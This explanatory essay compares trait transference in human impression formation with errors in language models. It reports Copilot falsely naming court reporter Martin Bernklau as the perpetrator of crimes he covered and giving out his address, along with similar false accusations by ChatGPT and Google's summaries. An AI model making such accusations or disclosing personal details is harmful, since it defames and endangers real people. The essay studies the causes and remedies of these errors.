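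The lie-detection simulation assumes that the task drew attention away from the behavior and toward whoever was pictured, because people believe they can spot liars by watching their faces. This shift would remove the actors' advantage without interrupting anyone's judgment. Crawford and colleagues' third study does not rule out this explanation, because it tested a different one, cognitive load. But the modelers chose the numbers to fit the explanation, so testing it would require measuring where participants look while they decide whether someone is lying.

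The fourth simulation, of the halo effect, is the least convincing because the model produced a halo for communicators that was clearly above zero, whereas the human data showed no reliable halo for them. The modelers added a second set of traits and linked each one to an implied trait, so that "smart" might go with "helpful". With these traits, the gap between right and wrong faces was 0.06 for actors and 0.02 for communicators, which Orghian and colleagues describe as a stronger halo for actors.

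A deeper problem is that MATIT is linear, so it adds the contributions of the face and the trait. The right face increases the activation of the behavior by about the same amount whichever trait appears with it, which is why the gaps for additional traits are almost the same as those for implied ones. "Rude" would receive the same boost as "smart", and the boost would be larger for actors than for communicators. But human ratings on traits of the opposite kind did not depend on whether the person was an actor or a communicator. The modelers left such traits out because they were not crucial to the demonstration, although including them would probably have shown that the model fails here.

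In the fifth simulation, the modelers varied the learning rate and the attention gap to see whether the first result depended on the specific values chosen. The result held over a broad range of values. Inference and transference were equally strong when the attention gap was very small, and transference disappeared when the gap was very large.

A model that fits any data explains nothing, so the modelers used the sixth and seventh simulations to look for results that the model could not produce. They wanted an experiment in which one effect should grow while the other shrinks. In the sixth, they showed the network every face repeatedly before the memorizing task. A two-process theorist might expect people to learn who had which role, which would increase false recognition for actors and reduce it for communicators. In the network, neither effect changed. In the seventh, they showed the network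 each pair of behavior and face twice, and both effects grew.

If inference and transference changed in opposite directions in either experiment, MATIT would be wrong. A weakness of the proposed tests is that the two-process view does not make firm predictions about their results. For the seventh, the thesis's main text predicts that repetition would reduce inference and increase transference, but its summary of the simulations gives the reverse. Carlston and Skowronski had already found opposite changes when they asked participants to recall the roles just before rating people, but Orghian and colleagues set this aside because the question came after memorizing, a stage their model does not cover.

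They claim only that the existing evidence does not require a second process. They do not defend the one-process view or claim to explain every difference between the effects, and they did not simulate the negativity effect. They also concede that opposite changes in people would not prove the two-process view, because a network with more layers could produce them by association. Their argument is persuasive for the difference in size and plausible for the lie-detection result, but it is not persuasive for the halo effect and leaves the negativity effect unexplained.

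### Does the actor get more attention?

The model depends on its assumption about attention, which Orghian tested in later experiments. In one, participants memorized a sentence, learned whether the next face would be the actor's or a random person's, and saw the face on one side of the screen. An arrow then appeared, and they reported which way it pointed. When the face was shown for 400 milliseconds and the arrow appeared on the opposite side, they took 424 milliseconds to respond after an actor's face and 401 after a random one. Actors' faces apparently held their attention slightly longer. There was no such difference when faces were shown for only 200 milliseconds.

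Participants in the eye-tracking experiments described earlier also paid more attention to actors, but the differences were small. They fixated on the actor's face an average of 10.8 times, compared with 10.0 for a random face, and 12.8 times, compared with 12.0 for a communicator's face. These are advantages of 7 or 8 percent, whereas the actor's face had an advantage of 100 percent in the first simulation. Fixation counts are a crude estimate of the model's activations, which represent attention within the mind as well as looking. But if the true difference in attention is close to 8 percent, MATIT predicts almost no difference between inference and transference. Orghian found no difference in those experiments, so the model may be right about them but fail to explain the larger differences that others have found.

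The model also implies that more attention to a communicator should produce more transference. But in the eye-tracking data, the size of the effect correlated with looking at actors' faces (r = .46) and not with looking at communicators' faces (r = .01). With only about 30 participants, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance. If the difference held up in a larger sample, attention alone would be a poor explanation for transference.

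Memory for faces raises a similar doubt. In the experiment with 67 participants, people recognized 48 percent of actors' faces and 41 percent of random faces when the sentence had implied the trait. When the sentence had stated the trait, they recognized 44 and 45 percent. Yet in the first experiment, sentences that stated the trait had produced by far the largest difference between actors and random faces. Better processing of the actor's face can hardly be the main cause of that difference, since people remembered both kinds of face about equally well after such sentences.

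Earlier experimenters tried to remove the attention difference by waiting until the end to reveal whether the pictured person was the actor. Transference still occurred and was still the weaker effect. Orghian replies that participants may have waited to process the material until they knew whether the person was the actor. This is possible, but the attention explanation is hard to refute if it can always appeal to attention that nobody observed.

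Even if attention explains the whole effect, association does not produce it entirely alone, because something has to direct attention to the actor, and a listener can do that only after understanding who did what. In MATIT, the modelers set the attention levels themselves, entering 0.5 for one face and 0.25 for another. They also give each person a separate node, so the network never has to work out which name a pronoun refers to or where a quotation ends. A language model has to extract all of this from text. MATIT's success is therefore not evidence that co-occurrence produces similar errors in language models, even though both are networks that learn by reducing prediction error.

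### Attribution to communicators

Both sides in the dispute about actors usually assume that transference is associative. *Re-examining Spontaneous Trait Transference from an Attributional Perspective* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, September 2025) tests that assumption by examining whether transference depends on particular moderators, conditions that make an effect stronger or weaker. If transference depended on conditions that matter to a reasoned judgment, such as whether the communicator had chosen the topic, listeners would seem to be judging Mary as well as linking her to a trait.

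The evidence for association without judgment is strongest where judgment would make no sense, as with bananas and randomly paired faces. Outside the laboratory, a communicator's choice of topic can be informative. In the study of dogs and their supposed owners, some participants stopped transferring traits once they had no reason to, while others continued. Both association and attribution may therefore contribute to the transference that experimenters measure, in proportions that depend on the situation.

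If attribution adds much to association, transference should be stronger for communicators than for random faces. Orghian's eye-tracking experiments allow a rough comparison. In one experiment, the gap in false recognition was 12 points for random faces. In the next, which used communicators, the gap averaged about 7 points across actors and communicators, with no detectable difference between the two groups. This gives no sign that communicators increase the effect, but these analyses included only 22 and 32 participants, and the experiments used different instructions. A better test would show all participants the same sentences beside the same faces, and randomly assign them to be told either that the people had chosen to make the remarks or that a computer had assigned the remarks to them.

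## Reporters named as offenders

Martin Bernklau reported on trials in the German city of Tübingen for decades. In 2024, he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that can search the web, to see how it presented his articles. Copilot's answers named him as the offender in cases he had covered.

Bernklau reads some of the answers aloud in a German television report, which the video company alugha translated into English. One described a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau who faced charges of abusing children and wards. In another he was a father who had allegedly abused his stepdaughter for years, and in a third a 37-year-old drug addict with a criminal record who had escaped and taken a hostage. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* mentions a fourth, in which he was an undertaker who exploited grieving women.

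Copilot also gave Bernklau's address and telephone number, with directions. When he asked whether he was really a convicted father, it confirmed that he was a father and said it was unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. This answer adds little evidence, because the accusation was already in the conversation and Bernklau had repeated it in his question.

The crimes Copilot attributed to Bernklau were real, but other people had committed them. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the child abuser, the escapee and the man who cheated widows were all defendants in cases he had reported on.

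Copilot made a bigger mistake than people do in transference experiments, because it attributed the act itself to the reporter. Mary's colleague can know that Adam is the one who never votes and still come to see Mary as slightly apathetic. The closest human error is confusing who did what, which Carlston and Skowronski tried to rule out as an explanation for transference.

Bernklau also told The Register (*Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered*, 2024) that Copilot had wrongly named him as the author of a play about the mass murderer Fritz Haarmann, which it had found on his blog. Harmless mistakes like this one may be more common than the published cases suggest, because people have little reason to complain about them.

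### Microsoft's response and the legal steps

The case became public in August 2024, when Bernklau told the German broadcaster SWR about it. He had hesitated because publicity would spread the accusations further, and had gone to the authorities first. According to The Decoder, the Tübingen public prosecutor's office declined to press charges on the grounds that no real person had written the accusations. Bernklau told The Register that prosecutors had turned him down twice.

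A data protection official in Bavaria had more success. Microsoft promised the official it would delete the false claims, and they disappeared for three days before Copilot began producing them again. Bernklau then hired a lawyer, who sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist demand. Microsoft told The Register that it had investigated and taken "appropriate and immediate action", without explaining what had gone wrong. It referred the television journalists to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers.

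By this time Copilot seemed to be blocking Bernklau's name altogether, though he said its behavior had been changing daily, even hourly, for three months. In September 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Copilot was answering questions about the case with a prepared text that explained the error and stated that Bernklau was not guilty.

Blocking and prepared answers are crude remedies. European data protection law gives people a right to have false information about them corrected, but heise online explains that developers cannot delete a single claim from a language model as they would delete an entry from a search index. They can filter what the model produces about a person, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says this would also suppress true information. Checking the sources would not help either, because Bernklau's articles were correct.

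In May 2026, Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, reported that Bernklau had initially failed when he sought legal action.

A German court took a stricter view in a case against Google that same month. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros per violation. Google's AI summaries had linked the publishers to scams and subscription traps. The judges held that such a summary is Google's own statement because it evaluates the search results and restates them in new words (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). They also rejected the defense that users could check the links themselves.

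Google announced an appeal, and the ruling does not bind Microsoft. But the Munich judges treated the company that runs the system as the source of the statement, which avoids the problem Bernklau met in Tübingen, where prosecutors looked for a human author and found none. The two approaches differ partly because a criminal charge needs a culpable person and an injunction does not.

### A whistleblower and an illustrator

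Brian Hood, an Australian whistleblower, had a similar experience a year before Bernklau. Hood had helped expose a bribery scandal at a company linked to Australia's central bank, and later became mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. Fortune (2023) reports that his constituents began telling him that, according to ChatGPT, he had served time in prison for bribery. *Can a ‘bot’ be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) describes a version in which Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and corruption and been sentenced to prison. In fact, he had been praised for his courage in exposing the scandal.

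In April 2023, Hood announced plans to sue OpenAI, in what might have been the first defamation case over ChatGPT's answers. He later dropped the case and told The Courier that the cost, which would have been tens of thousands of dollars, was "a huge factor". As a result, no court examined how the error happened.

The users' question may have contributed to the error. According to UTS (2024), the University of Technology Sydney, ChatGPT's answer about Hood's role in the scandal was apparently that he had been "involved in the payment of bribes". A question about someone's role in a bribery scandal presupposes that the person had one and leaves the model to supply it. Most people newspapers name in such stories are suspects. Hood was also a less clear-cut case than Bernklau, because a whistleblower usually comes from inside the organization and so has more in common with the offenders than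 a reporter covering a trial does.

In 2025, Google's AI summary named a graphic designer at the *Sydney Morning Herald* as the alleged murderer of a three-year-old girl who went missing in 1970, according to UTS (2026). The designer had illustrated a story about the girl, and the newspaper had credited the designer in the usual way. A politician had named the alleged murderer under parliamentary privilege, which protects speakers in parliament from defamation suits. Google quickly corrected the summary.

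The designer was credited as the story's illustrator and wrote none of it, so their connection to the crime was very weak. This makes the case similar to the experiments in which people attached a trait to a bystander's face. It also shows that the error continued in models later than those of 2023 and 2024.

As a test, Bernklau also entered the name of a criminal judge he knew in Tübingen. Copilot named the judge as the offender in a case from a few weeks earlier, in which the judge had convicted a psychotherapist of sexual abuse. Bernklau is the only source for this example, but it is consistent with heise online's warning that lawyers and judges are at risk as well as journalists.

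These cases show that the error happens to people in several roles and with products from three companies, but they don't show how often. A case becomes known only if someone looks up the name, recognizes the answer as false and is willing to repeat it in public, and nobody counts the court reporters whom chatbots describe correctly. The cases also don't reveal the cause, because the people affected saw only the answers and not what the system had retrieved or learned.

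### How a byline could become an accusation

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, suggested in the Nieman Lab article that the model responded to questions about Bernklau with words about crimes because those were the words most strongly associated with his name. Bernklau had spent years writing about abuse, violence and fraud. Thorne assumed that Bernklau's articles were in the training data, and he did not test his explanation.

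An example with invented numbers shows how strong such an association can be. Suppose the training data include a million newspaper articles. A certain reporter's byline appears in 400 of them, the word "convicted" appears in 20,000, and 300 articles contain both. If the byline and the word were unrelated, the expected number of articles with both would be

400 × 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 8

The actual number is 37.5 times as high. Linguists usually express such a ratio as a logarithm to base 2, called pointwise mutual information:

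log₂(300 / 8) ≈ 5.2 bits

Each bit is a doubling, so 5.2 bits is a very strong association. Yet no article states that the reporter was convicted of anything.

A burglar's name might appear in only five of the million articles, all of which contain "convicted". We would expect 0.1 such articles by chance, so the ratio is 50 and the association is about 5.6 bits. By this measure, the reporter and the burglar are almost indistinguishable. Like the links in MATIT, it shows that a name and a word are associated but not how they are related.

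A language model has far more information than this calculation uses. It processes words in order, and it can learn that a name after "by" at the top of an article plays a different role from a name before "was convicted". If it makes full use of that difference, the association does no harm. Models do use it much of the time, since they could hardly summarize news articles otherwise.

The error may arise when someone asks "Who is Martin Bernklau?" The natural answer is a sentence with his name as the subject, but a reporter's articles contain very few of those. His name is in the byline, and the sentences below it are about other people. The model therefore has little training on sentences about him, so it may rely on the words that usually accompany his name and on what tends to be true of similar names.

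Guessing this way can work well on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 names so strongly associated with "convicted" belong to offenders and five to reporters, lawyers and judges. A model that always guesses "offender" would be right 95 percent of the time and wrong about every reporter. Training would do little to correct this, because it penalizes the model only when the text contains a sentence about the reporter that the model predicts badly.

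Thorne concludes that a permanent fix would require removing Bernklau's name as the author of the articles. This would break the association, but it would also remove the best evidence that he is a journalist. Adding a few sentences that describe him as a court reporter might work better, since the articles lack such a description. Experiments could test whether a few sentences can outweigh hundreds of bylines.

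### Experiments on co-occurrence and fact

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi studied models whose training text is public, so they could count how often two terms appeared together. The models tended to rank words that often appeared with the subject of a question above the correct answer. A model with this bias might name Toronto as the capital of Canada if "Canada" appears more often with "Toronto" than with "Ottawa".

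The bias persisted in larger models and after further training on the facts in question. Kang and Choi also left out of that training the facts whose two terms often appear together, so that the model could not rely on co-occurrence. This helped models memorize the rare facts that remained, but did not help them recall rare facts that were missing from the training. The correct answer about someone like Bernklau is a rare fact, so a general remedy of this kind would probably not help him.

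In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), Xiao Zhang, Miao Li and Ji Wu trained existing models further on texts that stated facts the models did not know, then asked them questions. The models managed simple questions but did much worse when they had to reason with a new fact, for instance by combining it with a second one. Zhang, Li and Wu conclude that the models had mainly learned which words appear together.

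They also found signs that models store the two kinds of knowledge in different places. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one below. Knowledge of co-occurrence was mostly in the middle layers, while facts the model could reason with were in the lower ones.

Both of their remedies make it harder for the model to rely on co-occurrence. The first is to train on text that implies a fact instead of stating it, so the model has to work out the relation to predict the next word. The second, for text that states facts directly, is to train the model, restore its upper layers to their earlier state while keeping what the lower layers have learned, and train again. Both remedies improved the models' answers to questions that required reasoning.

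The experiments addressed a different failure from the one with bylines. In the experiments, a true fact appeared in the texts, but the models learned it too superficially to use it. With a court reporter, the false claim that the reporter is an offender never appears in the texts, and the true claim that the person is a reporter is often missing too. Forgetting the co-occurrence might remove the link between the reporter and "convicted", but it would not teach the model that the person is a reporter. The first remedy looks more promising, because a developer could write texts that make sense only to a reader who understands who wrote the article and who stood trial.

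### When a common pattern hides an exception

A second line of research concerns models that neglect one part of a question. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), Yuji Zhang and colleagues showed that models can combine true statements into false ones even when their training text contains no errors. They called the cause knowledge overshadowing. When a question contains two conditions and one is much more common in the training data, the model may answer as if the other were absent.

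A question about someone who appears in crime stories as their author has this form, with a common condition and an exception that changes the answer. A person who appears in crime stories is usually a suspect or a victim, but this person wrote them.

The researchers measured the effect by training models on data in which they controlled how much more common one pattern was than the other. A follow-up in 2025, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, found that the error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of that ratio. If m is the number of examples of the common pattern and n the number of examples of the rare one,

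error rate ≈ a + b × log(m / n)

where a and b are constants that the experimenters estimate from data. Suppose the error rate is 20 percent when the common pattern is 10 times as frequent and 35 percent when it is 100 times as frequent. The law then predicts 50 percent at 1,000 times. (These percentages are invented.) Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, so doubling the number of examples of the exception would help only a little. The straight line can't continue forever, since it would eventually pass 100 percent.

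The error rate also rose as the common part of the text grew longer relative to the part that distinguishes the exception. This seems especially relevant to bylines, because a court report may have 600 words about a crime and only two words naming its writer.

Less intuitively, the error rate rose with the size of the model. A bigger model generalizes more readily from the common pattern, and so overrides the exception more often. But the experiments used much smaller models than today's and kept the training data fixed, whereas developers have since changed the data, the later stages of training and the use of web search all at once. The result therefore does not mean that the chatbots of late 2026 make more byline errors than Copilot did in 2024. Finding out would require measuring the error directly in current models.

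Yuji Zhang and colleagues used the effect to design a remedy that requires no retraining. Their method, CoDa, hides parts of the prompt and checks whether the model's predictions change. If hiding a detail makes little difference, the model was probably neglecting it. CoDa then favors the words that depend on that detail. In simplified form, it scores each possible next word w as

score(w) = log₂ p(w | full prompt) − log₂ p(w | prompt with the detail hidden)

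Suppose a user asks about "the court reporter" followed by a name. With the full prompt, the model gives "convicted" a probability of 0.20 and "covered" 0.10. With "court reporter" hidden, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.02. (All four numbers are invented.) "Convicted" then scores −0.6 and "covered" scores 2.3. The model would originally have ranked "convicted" higher, but with these scores it ranks "covered" higher, which fits a reporter.

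The 2025 paper reports improvements of 27.9 percent on the researchers' own test of overshadowing and 13.1 percent on MemoTrap, which asks models to end a familiar saying in an unfamiliar way. It also reports an 18.3 percent improvement on NQ-Swap, where a document contradicts the answer the model has learned. This result matters most for chatbots that search the web, because it suggests that the method helps a model follow the pages it retrieves.

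CoDa would not have helped with Bernklau's question at first. He entered only his name and town, so the prompt contained no mention of reporting for CoDa to strengthen. The method might have helped once Copilot had retrieved an article with his byline, if the text marked the name as the author's.

### Did Copilot misread a web page?

The explanation so far has been that the false link was in the model's weights. But Copilot combined a language model with results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so it could have made the mistake while answering.

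A search for "Martin Bernklau" and "Tübingen" would find his court reports. Software that extracts the text may discard much of the layout that readers use to identify the byline. Search results for a name are usually about that person, so the model may treat a report about a man who abused a child as a description of Bernklau.

German court reporting makes the mistake easier to make because newspapers usually withhold defendants' full names and write something like "a 54-year-old man from the Calw district". The reporter's name may then be the only full name on the page. One of Copilot's answers, quoted by heise online, began with a 54-year-old man "named Martin Bernklau from Tübingen/Calw district". The model seems to have taken a sentence about an unnamed defendant and filled in the only name available.

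Other details suggest that Copilot drew on retrieved pages. It gave Bernklau's age as 54 in one answer and 37 in another, perhaps because it drew on reports about two different defendants. A general association between his name and crime would not supply ages, a district or a confession, although models sometimes memorize whole passages of their training data. Telephone numbers and directions are more likely to come from a search than from the model's weights. The play that Copilot attributed to Bernklau was on his blog, where a search would find it.

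The Tübingen case is perhaps the best clue, because the judge had decided it only a few weeks earlier and developers rarely finish training and release a model that quickly. If Bernklau's account is accurate, Copilot almost certainly found the case online rather than in its training data. The same may apply to the illustrator in Sydney, since Google's summaries draw on search results and the accusation combined the illustrator's credit with the subject of a single story.

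According to UTS, Google's summary in the Munich case cited a law firm's warning notice as a source about the publishers, but the notice was about another company. The case shows that a search-based system can attach a page's accusation to the wrong name. It is not an example of a reporter being named as the offender, because the publishers had not reported on any crime.

In Hood's case, by contrast, the false claim must have come from the model's weights, perhaps with help from the wording of the question, because ChatGPT did not yet search the web for ordinary users when his constituents saw the accusation. Both kinds of error therefore probably occur, and an explanation that fits one case does not necessarily apply to another.

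Two journalists tried Copilot after the Bernklau case became public. The Decoder's writer asked who Martin Bernklau was and received an accurate summary of the affair, based on the SWR report. Copilot was therefore using pages only days or weeks old. Oddly, the sources it linked to included videos about the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, and only the fourth video was Bernklau's.

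The Register's reporter asked Copilot about himself and got a passable summary with links. When he asked for a list of his articles, Copilot invented titles on topics he had covered. On a second attempt, it returned real articles. This suggests that Copilot sometimes searched and sometimes answered without searching, so Bernklau's false answers could have arisen either way. The invented titles could mean that the model had linked the reporter's name to his subjects without having memorized any particular article, but the topics could also have come from the earlier summary in the same conversation.

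The return of the accusations after three days does not help decide between the explanations, because a filter that stopped working would let them through whether they came from the model's weights or from web pages.

### How to tell the two apart

Microsoft could probably have found the cause by checking its records of which pages, if any, Copilot had retrieved for each answer. If a retrieved page described a 54-year-old defendant and carried Bernklau's byline, by far the most likely cause would be that Copilot misread the page. If Copilot had retrieved nothing, the claim must have come from the model's weights.

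Outsiders can run a partial test by turning off web search, but they need to repeat the question many times because a chatbot's answers vary. If a model makes the accusation in one answer out of 20, it takes about 60 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Each attempt should start a new conversation so that an earlier accusation cannot influence later answers.

Invented names allow a cleaner test of misreading. An experimenter could take real court reports, replace the reporter's name with one that appears nowhere in the training data, and give the model the altered pages as search results. If the model names the invented reporter as the offender as often as the real one, little of the error comes from what it learned about the real name in training. If it makes the error only with the real name, an existing association is probably distorting how it reads the page.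 The experimenter could also compare reports that name the defendant with reports that do not. If a missing name contributes to the error, naming the defendant should reduce it.

Researchers would have to control the training data to test the weights. They could write articles under the bylines of invented reporters, train an open model on them, and then ask it about the reporters with no articles in the prompt. Some reporters would have 10 articles about crime and others 1,000, all with the same layout, so that the reporters differed only in how often their names appeared with crimes. Thorne's explanation predicts more false accusations against the reporters with more articles. A model that had learned what a byline means should make fewer, since each additional article is more evidence that the person is a reporter.

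Such an experiment could use the strict comparison from the human studies. One invented reporter would write only about fraud and another only about arson, and the experimenter would ask the model whether each reporter had committed each crime. If the model attributes both crimes equally to both reporters, it has learned only that names in crime stories belong to criminals. If it attributes mainly fraud to the first and mainly arson to the second, it has attached to each reporter the specific acts that reporter described, which is much closer to what Todorov and Uleman measured with faces.

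## Traits that spread by presence in the prompt

The wording of a prompt can also lead a model to attribute an unfounded trait to someone. One way is semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant concept in the prompt influences the output. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver".

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* and measured it in 13 models. They wrote 109 prompts that each contain a concept, such as an animal, a color or an occupation, and paired each with a control that leaves the concept out. The control for "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" was "His favorite food is". They then used software that scores similarity in meaning to find which completion was closer to "koalas". The leak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the prompt with the concept produced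 the closer completion, with ties counting as half. If the concept made no difference, the rate would be 50 percent.

All 13 models showed leakage. On one of three similarity measures, the rates ranged from 67 to 78 percent, with GPT-4o at 77. Two human judges who did not know the study's purpose also found leakage, though their rate for one Llama model was 67 percent, compared with the software's 71 to 77 percent. Llama models further trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without that training. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards answers with more content, such as "eucalyptus leaves" rather than the more generic "pizza".

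A leak rate of 75 percent does not mean that three answers in four leak. If the concept decides a share q of the pairs and chance decides the rest, then

leak rate = q + (1 − q) / 2

so 75 percent corresponds to a concept that matters in half the pairs. The rate also ignores how far each answer moved.

In some of the leaks, a trait given for one person affected how the model described someone else. When a prompt stated that John likes dolphins, a Llama model wrote that his father was a marine biologist. When another stated that a woman loved music, GPT-4o wrote that her nephew was accused of stealing her vinyl collection. But these are poor examples of an unfounded link, because a marine biologist's son may well like dolphins, and the records belonged to the woman who loved music.

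### A concept that belongs to somebody else

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) wrote 246 prompts with irrelevant concepts and no family ties, and put each into three forms. In two forms, the concept and the unfinished sentence were about the same person, identified by a pronoun or by name. In the third, they were about different people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The control prompt contained only the unfinished sentence about Michael.

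Chen and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 3 to 8 billion weights each. All nine had leak rates for Michael well above 50 percent, and four leaked more when the concept belonged to Henry than when it belonged to the person in question. They conclude that a concept leaks because it is present in the context, whether or not the text attributes it to the person.

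A second experiment tested whether gender stereotypes spread in the same way. It used 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store, ballet or wrestling, and 21 neutral ones, such as a coffee shop. In the direct condition, the person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In the indirect condition, the concept is only nearby, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The matching controls were "Someone shopped at some store" and "Someone was walking down the street". Four wordings for each concept in each condition made 1,160 prompts. The models predicted the person's gender ten times per prompt, both by completing a sentence and by answering a question.

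In the indirect condition, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 percent with the control to 34.8 percent. Averaged over all the stereotyped concepts, the indirect shift was 73 percent as large as the direct one.

A model that has to guess someone's gender may grab any available clue, so a more telling result comes from before the question. For the four models without instruction training, Chen and colleagues measured how likely the next word after the opening sentence was to be female (such as "she") or male (such as "he"):

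shift = log(P(female) / P(male)) with the concept − log(P(female) / P(male)) with the control

The sign is reversed for concepts associated with men, so a positive number always means a shift toward the stereotype. The average shift was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, or 81 percent as much. If the logarithms are natural, 0.66 means a concept in the background nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped pronoun. In the indirect condition, 119 of the 124 concepts shifted the odds toward the stereotype.

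Neutral control concepts in the background also moved all four models slightly toward female words, by 0.11 to 0.23. This shift largely cancels out in the average, but it makes the effect of female concepts look larger and the effect of male concepts look smaller. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the indirect shift for male concepts was only 0.08.

Some of the indirect sentences also give the model a fair reason for its guess. One wording is "Someone saw an online ad for" followed by the store's name, and advertisers aim cosmetics ads at women. Walking past a shop is much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues pool the four wordings, so their averages do not show how much of the effect comes from the least informative ones.

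Another wording, such as "Someone mentioned a friend working as a midwife", almost reproduces the situation of Mary and Adam. The speaker is a communicator, and the stereotyped concept applies to the friend. Separate results for this sentence would come the closest yet to measuring transference in a language model. Even then, guessing that the speaker is female would be partly reasonable, because people often have friends of their own gender.

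### How close this comes to transference

In both cases, a concept affects the impression of someone the text does not attribute it to. But gender is not a trait that an act implies, and most people in these prompts did not describe anyone.

A more important difference is that the strict human tests compare people. Participants must associate "intelligent" with Paul, who mentioned his clever friend, more than with other people in the experiment, so any general tendency to think of intelligence cancels out. Chen and colleagues' prompts contain one concept and ask about one person, so the same tendency would count as leakage. If a sentence about koalas made "eucalyptus" equally likely for Henry, Michael and a stranger, their method would record leakage, but the human method would record no transference. They conclude that a concept's presence in the prompt is enough to produce leakage, which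 suggests that much of the effect comes from this general tendency.

Semantic leakage may therefore have more in common with priming, in which one word makes people quicker to think of related words. Gonen and colleagues note this similarity. Orghian found a similar word effect in people, in which "chess" calls up "smart".

The result also doesn't rule out inference. People seldom write "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" unless the two sentences are related. A model trained to predict human writing may therefore complete the second sentence with something related to koalas, as a joke or a children's story would. That completion would be a reasonable prediction of the text rather than a mistaken inference about Michael. A prompt could state that the sentences were paired at random, as experimenters told participants in 1998, but neither leakage study tried this.

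### Illusory correlation in people and models

People also see relationships in data that contain none. In classic demonstrations of illusory correlation, people read about a large group and a small group that behave equally well, and come to associate the small group with the rarer, bad behavior. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave tasks of this kind to people and nine models, and collected about 100 responses per task from people and from each model.

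In one task, participants read 39 statements about two communities of animals. The larger community had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so 69 percent of each community's acts were good. Participants then chose a teammate from one community. In another, they chose between two companies with different amounts of news but the same proportion of good news. In the third, they read two stories with suggestive coincidences and rated how connected the events were, from 1 to 7.

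| Task | Neutral answer | People | Average of models | Models with no reliable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 50% | 46% | 15% | none |
| Chose the smaller company | 50% | 40% | 31% | GPT-5.2 (43%), Llama 8B (48%), Gemma 2 9B (66%) |
| Rated the events as connected | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | a small DeepSeek model (4.14) |

The models usually showed a stronger effect than people, whose preference for the larger community could easily have been due to chance. Mai and colleagues name only Llama and Gemma in their text as exceptions on the company task, but their figures show that GPT-5.2 was one too. When the models reasoned step by step before choosing a community, the gap between them and people shrank from 31 to 20 points.

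The 50 percent baseline is questionable, because choosing the larger community can be sensible. Suppose that someone begins by considering every possible rate of good behavior equally likely. After reading the statements, the best estimate of a community's rate is (good acts + 1) / (all acts + 2):

larger community: 19 / 28 = 67.9 percent

smaller community: 10 / 15 = 66.7 percent

A participant who reasons this way should pick the larger community every time. The models' low figures may partly reflect consistent choices rather than a belief in a false relationship.

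In one control test, Mai and colleagues removed two good acts from the larger community, leaving 16 good and 8 bad. The same formula now gives it 65.4 percent, so the smaller community is slightly better. Yet the four models tested chose the smaller community only 22 to 35 percent of the time. This is better evidence of a bias toward whatever the text mentions more, although the smaller community's advantage was tiny. In another control, both communities had 13 statements and the same record, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 still favored one of them, so some of their original preference had nothing to do with the amount of information.

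The ratings of coincidences are easier to interpret. Four models gave average ratings below 3 when the order of events counted against a connection and above 6.6 when records confirmed one. The models could distinguish good evidence from bad, but three of them rated the ambiguous stories well above the midpoint.

This supports the idea that models, like people, can infer a nonexistent relationship from how often things are mentioned. It is only indirect evidence about transference, because every statement in the group tasks named the right community and the tasks included no communicator whom the models could confuse with an actor.

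### How a model keeps track of who has what

Unlike MATIT, the network that imitates transference by association, a language model must infer from the text which properties belong to which person. It computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can change these numbers and see how the model's answers change.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used this method on short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. They concluded that the model attaches an abstract marker, called a binding ID, to each name and each country. The activations at "Alice" combine the name with a marker, and those at "France" combine the country with a matching marker. Bob and Thailand get a different pair. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves Thailand,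 the country whose marker matches his, and outputs "Bangkok".

The combination appears to be simple addition:

activation at "France" = representation of France + marker for pair 1

If so, an experimenter should be able to subtract one marker and add another. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two markers and used it to swap the markers on the countries. A Llama model with about 30 billion weights answered 99 to 100 percent of questions correctly before the swap and at most 3 percent afterwards, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the markers on both the names and the countries brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

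They also varied the distance between markers. When two markers were close together, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing between two people. A model could therefore attribute Adam's apathy to Mary because it confused their markers, even if it didn't associate Mary with apathy. Every sufficiently large model in the two families they studied used binding IDs, and larger models used them more reliably. In one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism.

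The order in which people appear also matters. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes an internal code for the order of names and properties. Changing this code changes which properties the model links to which names.

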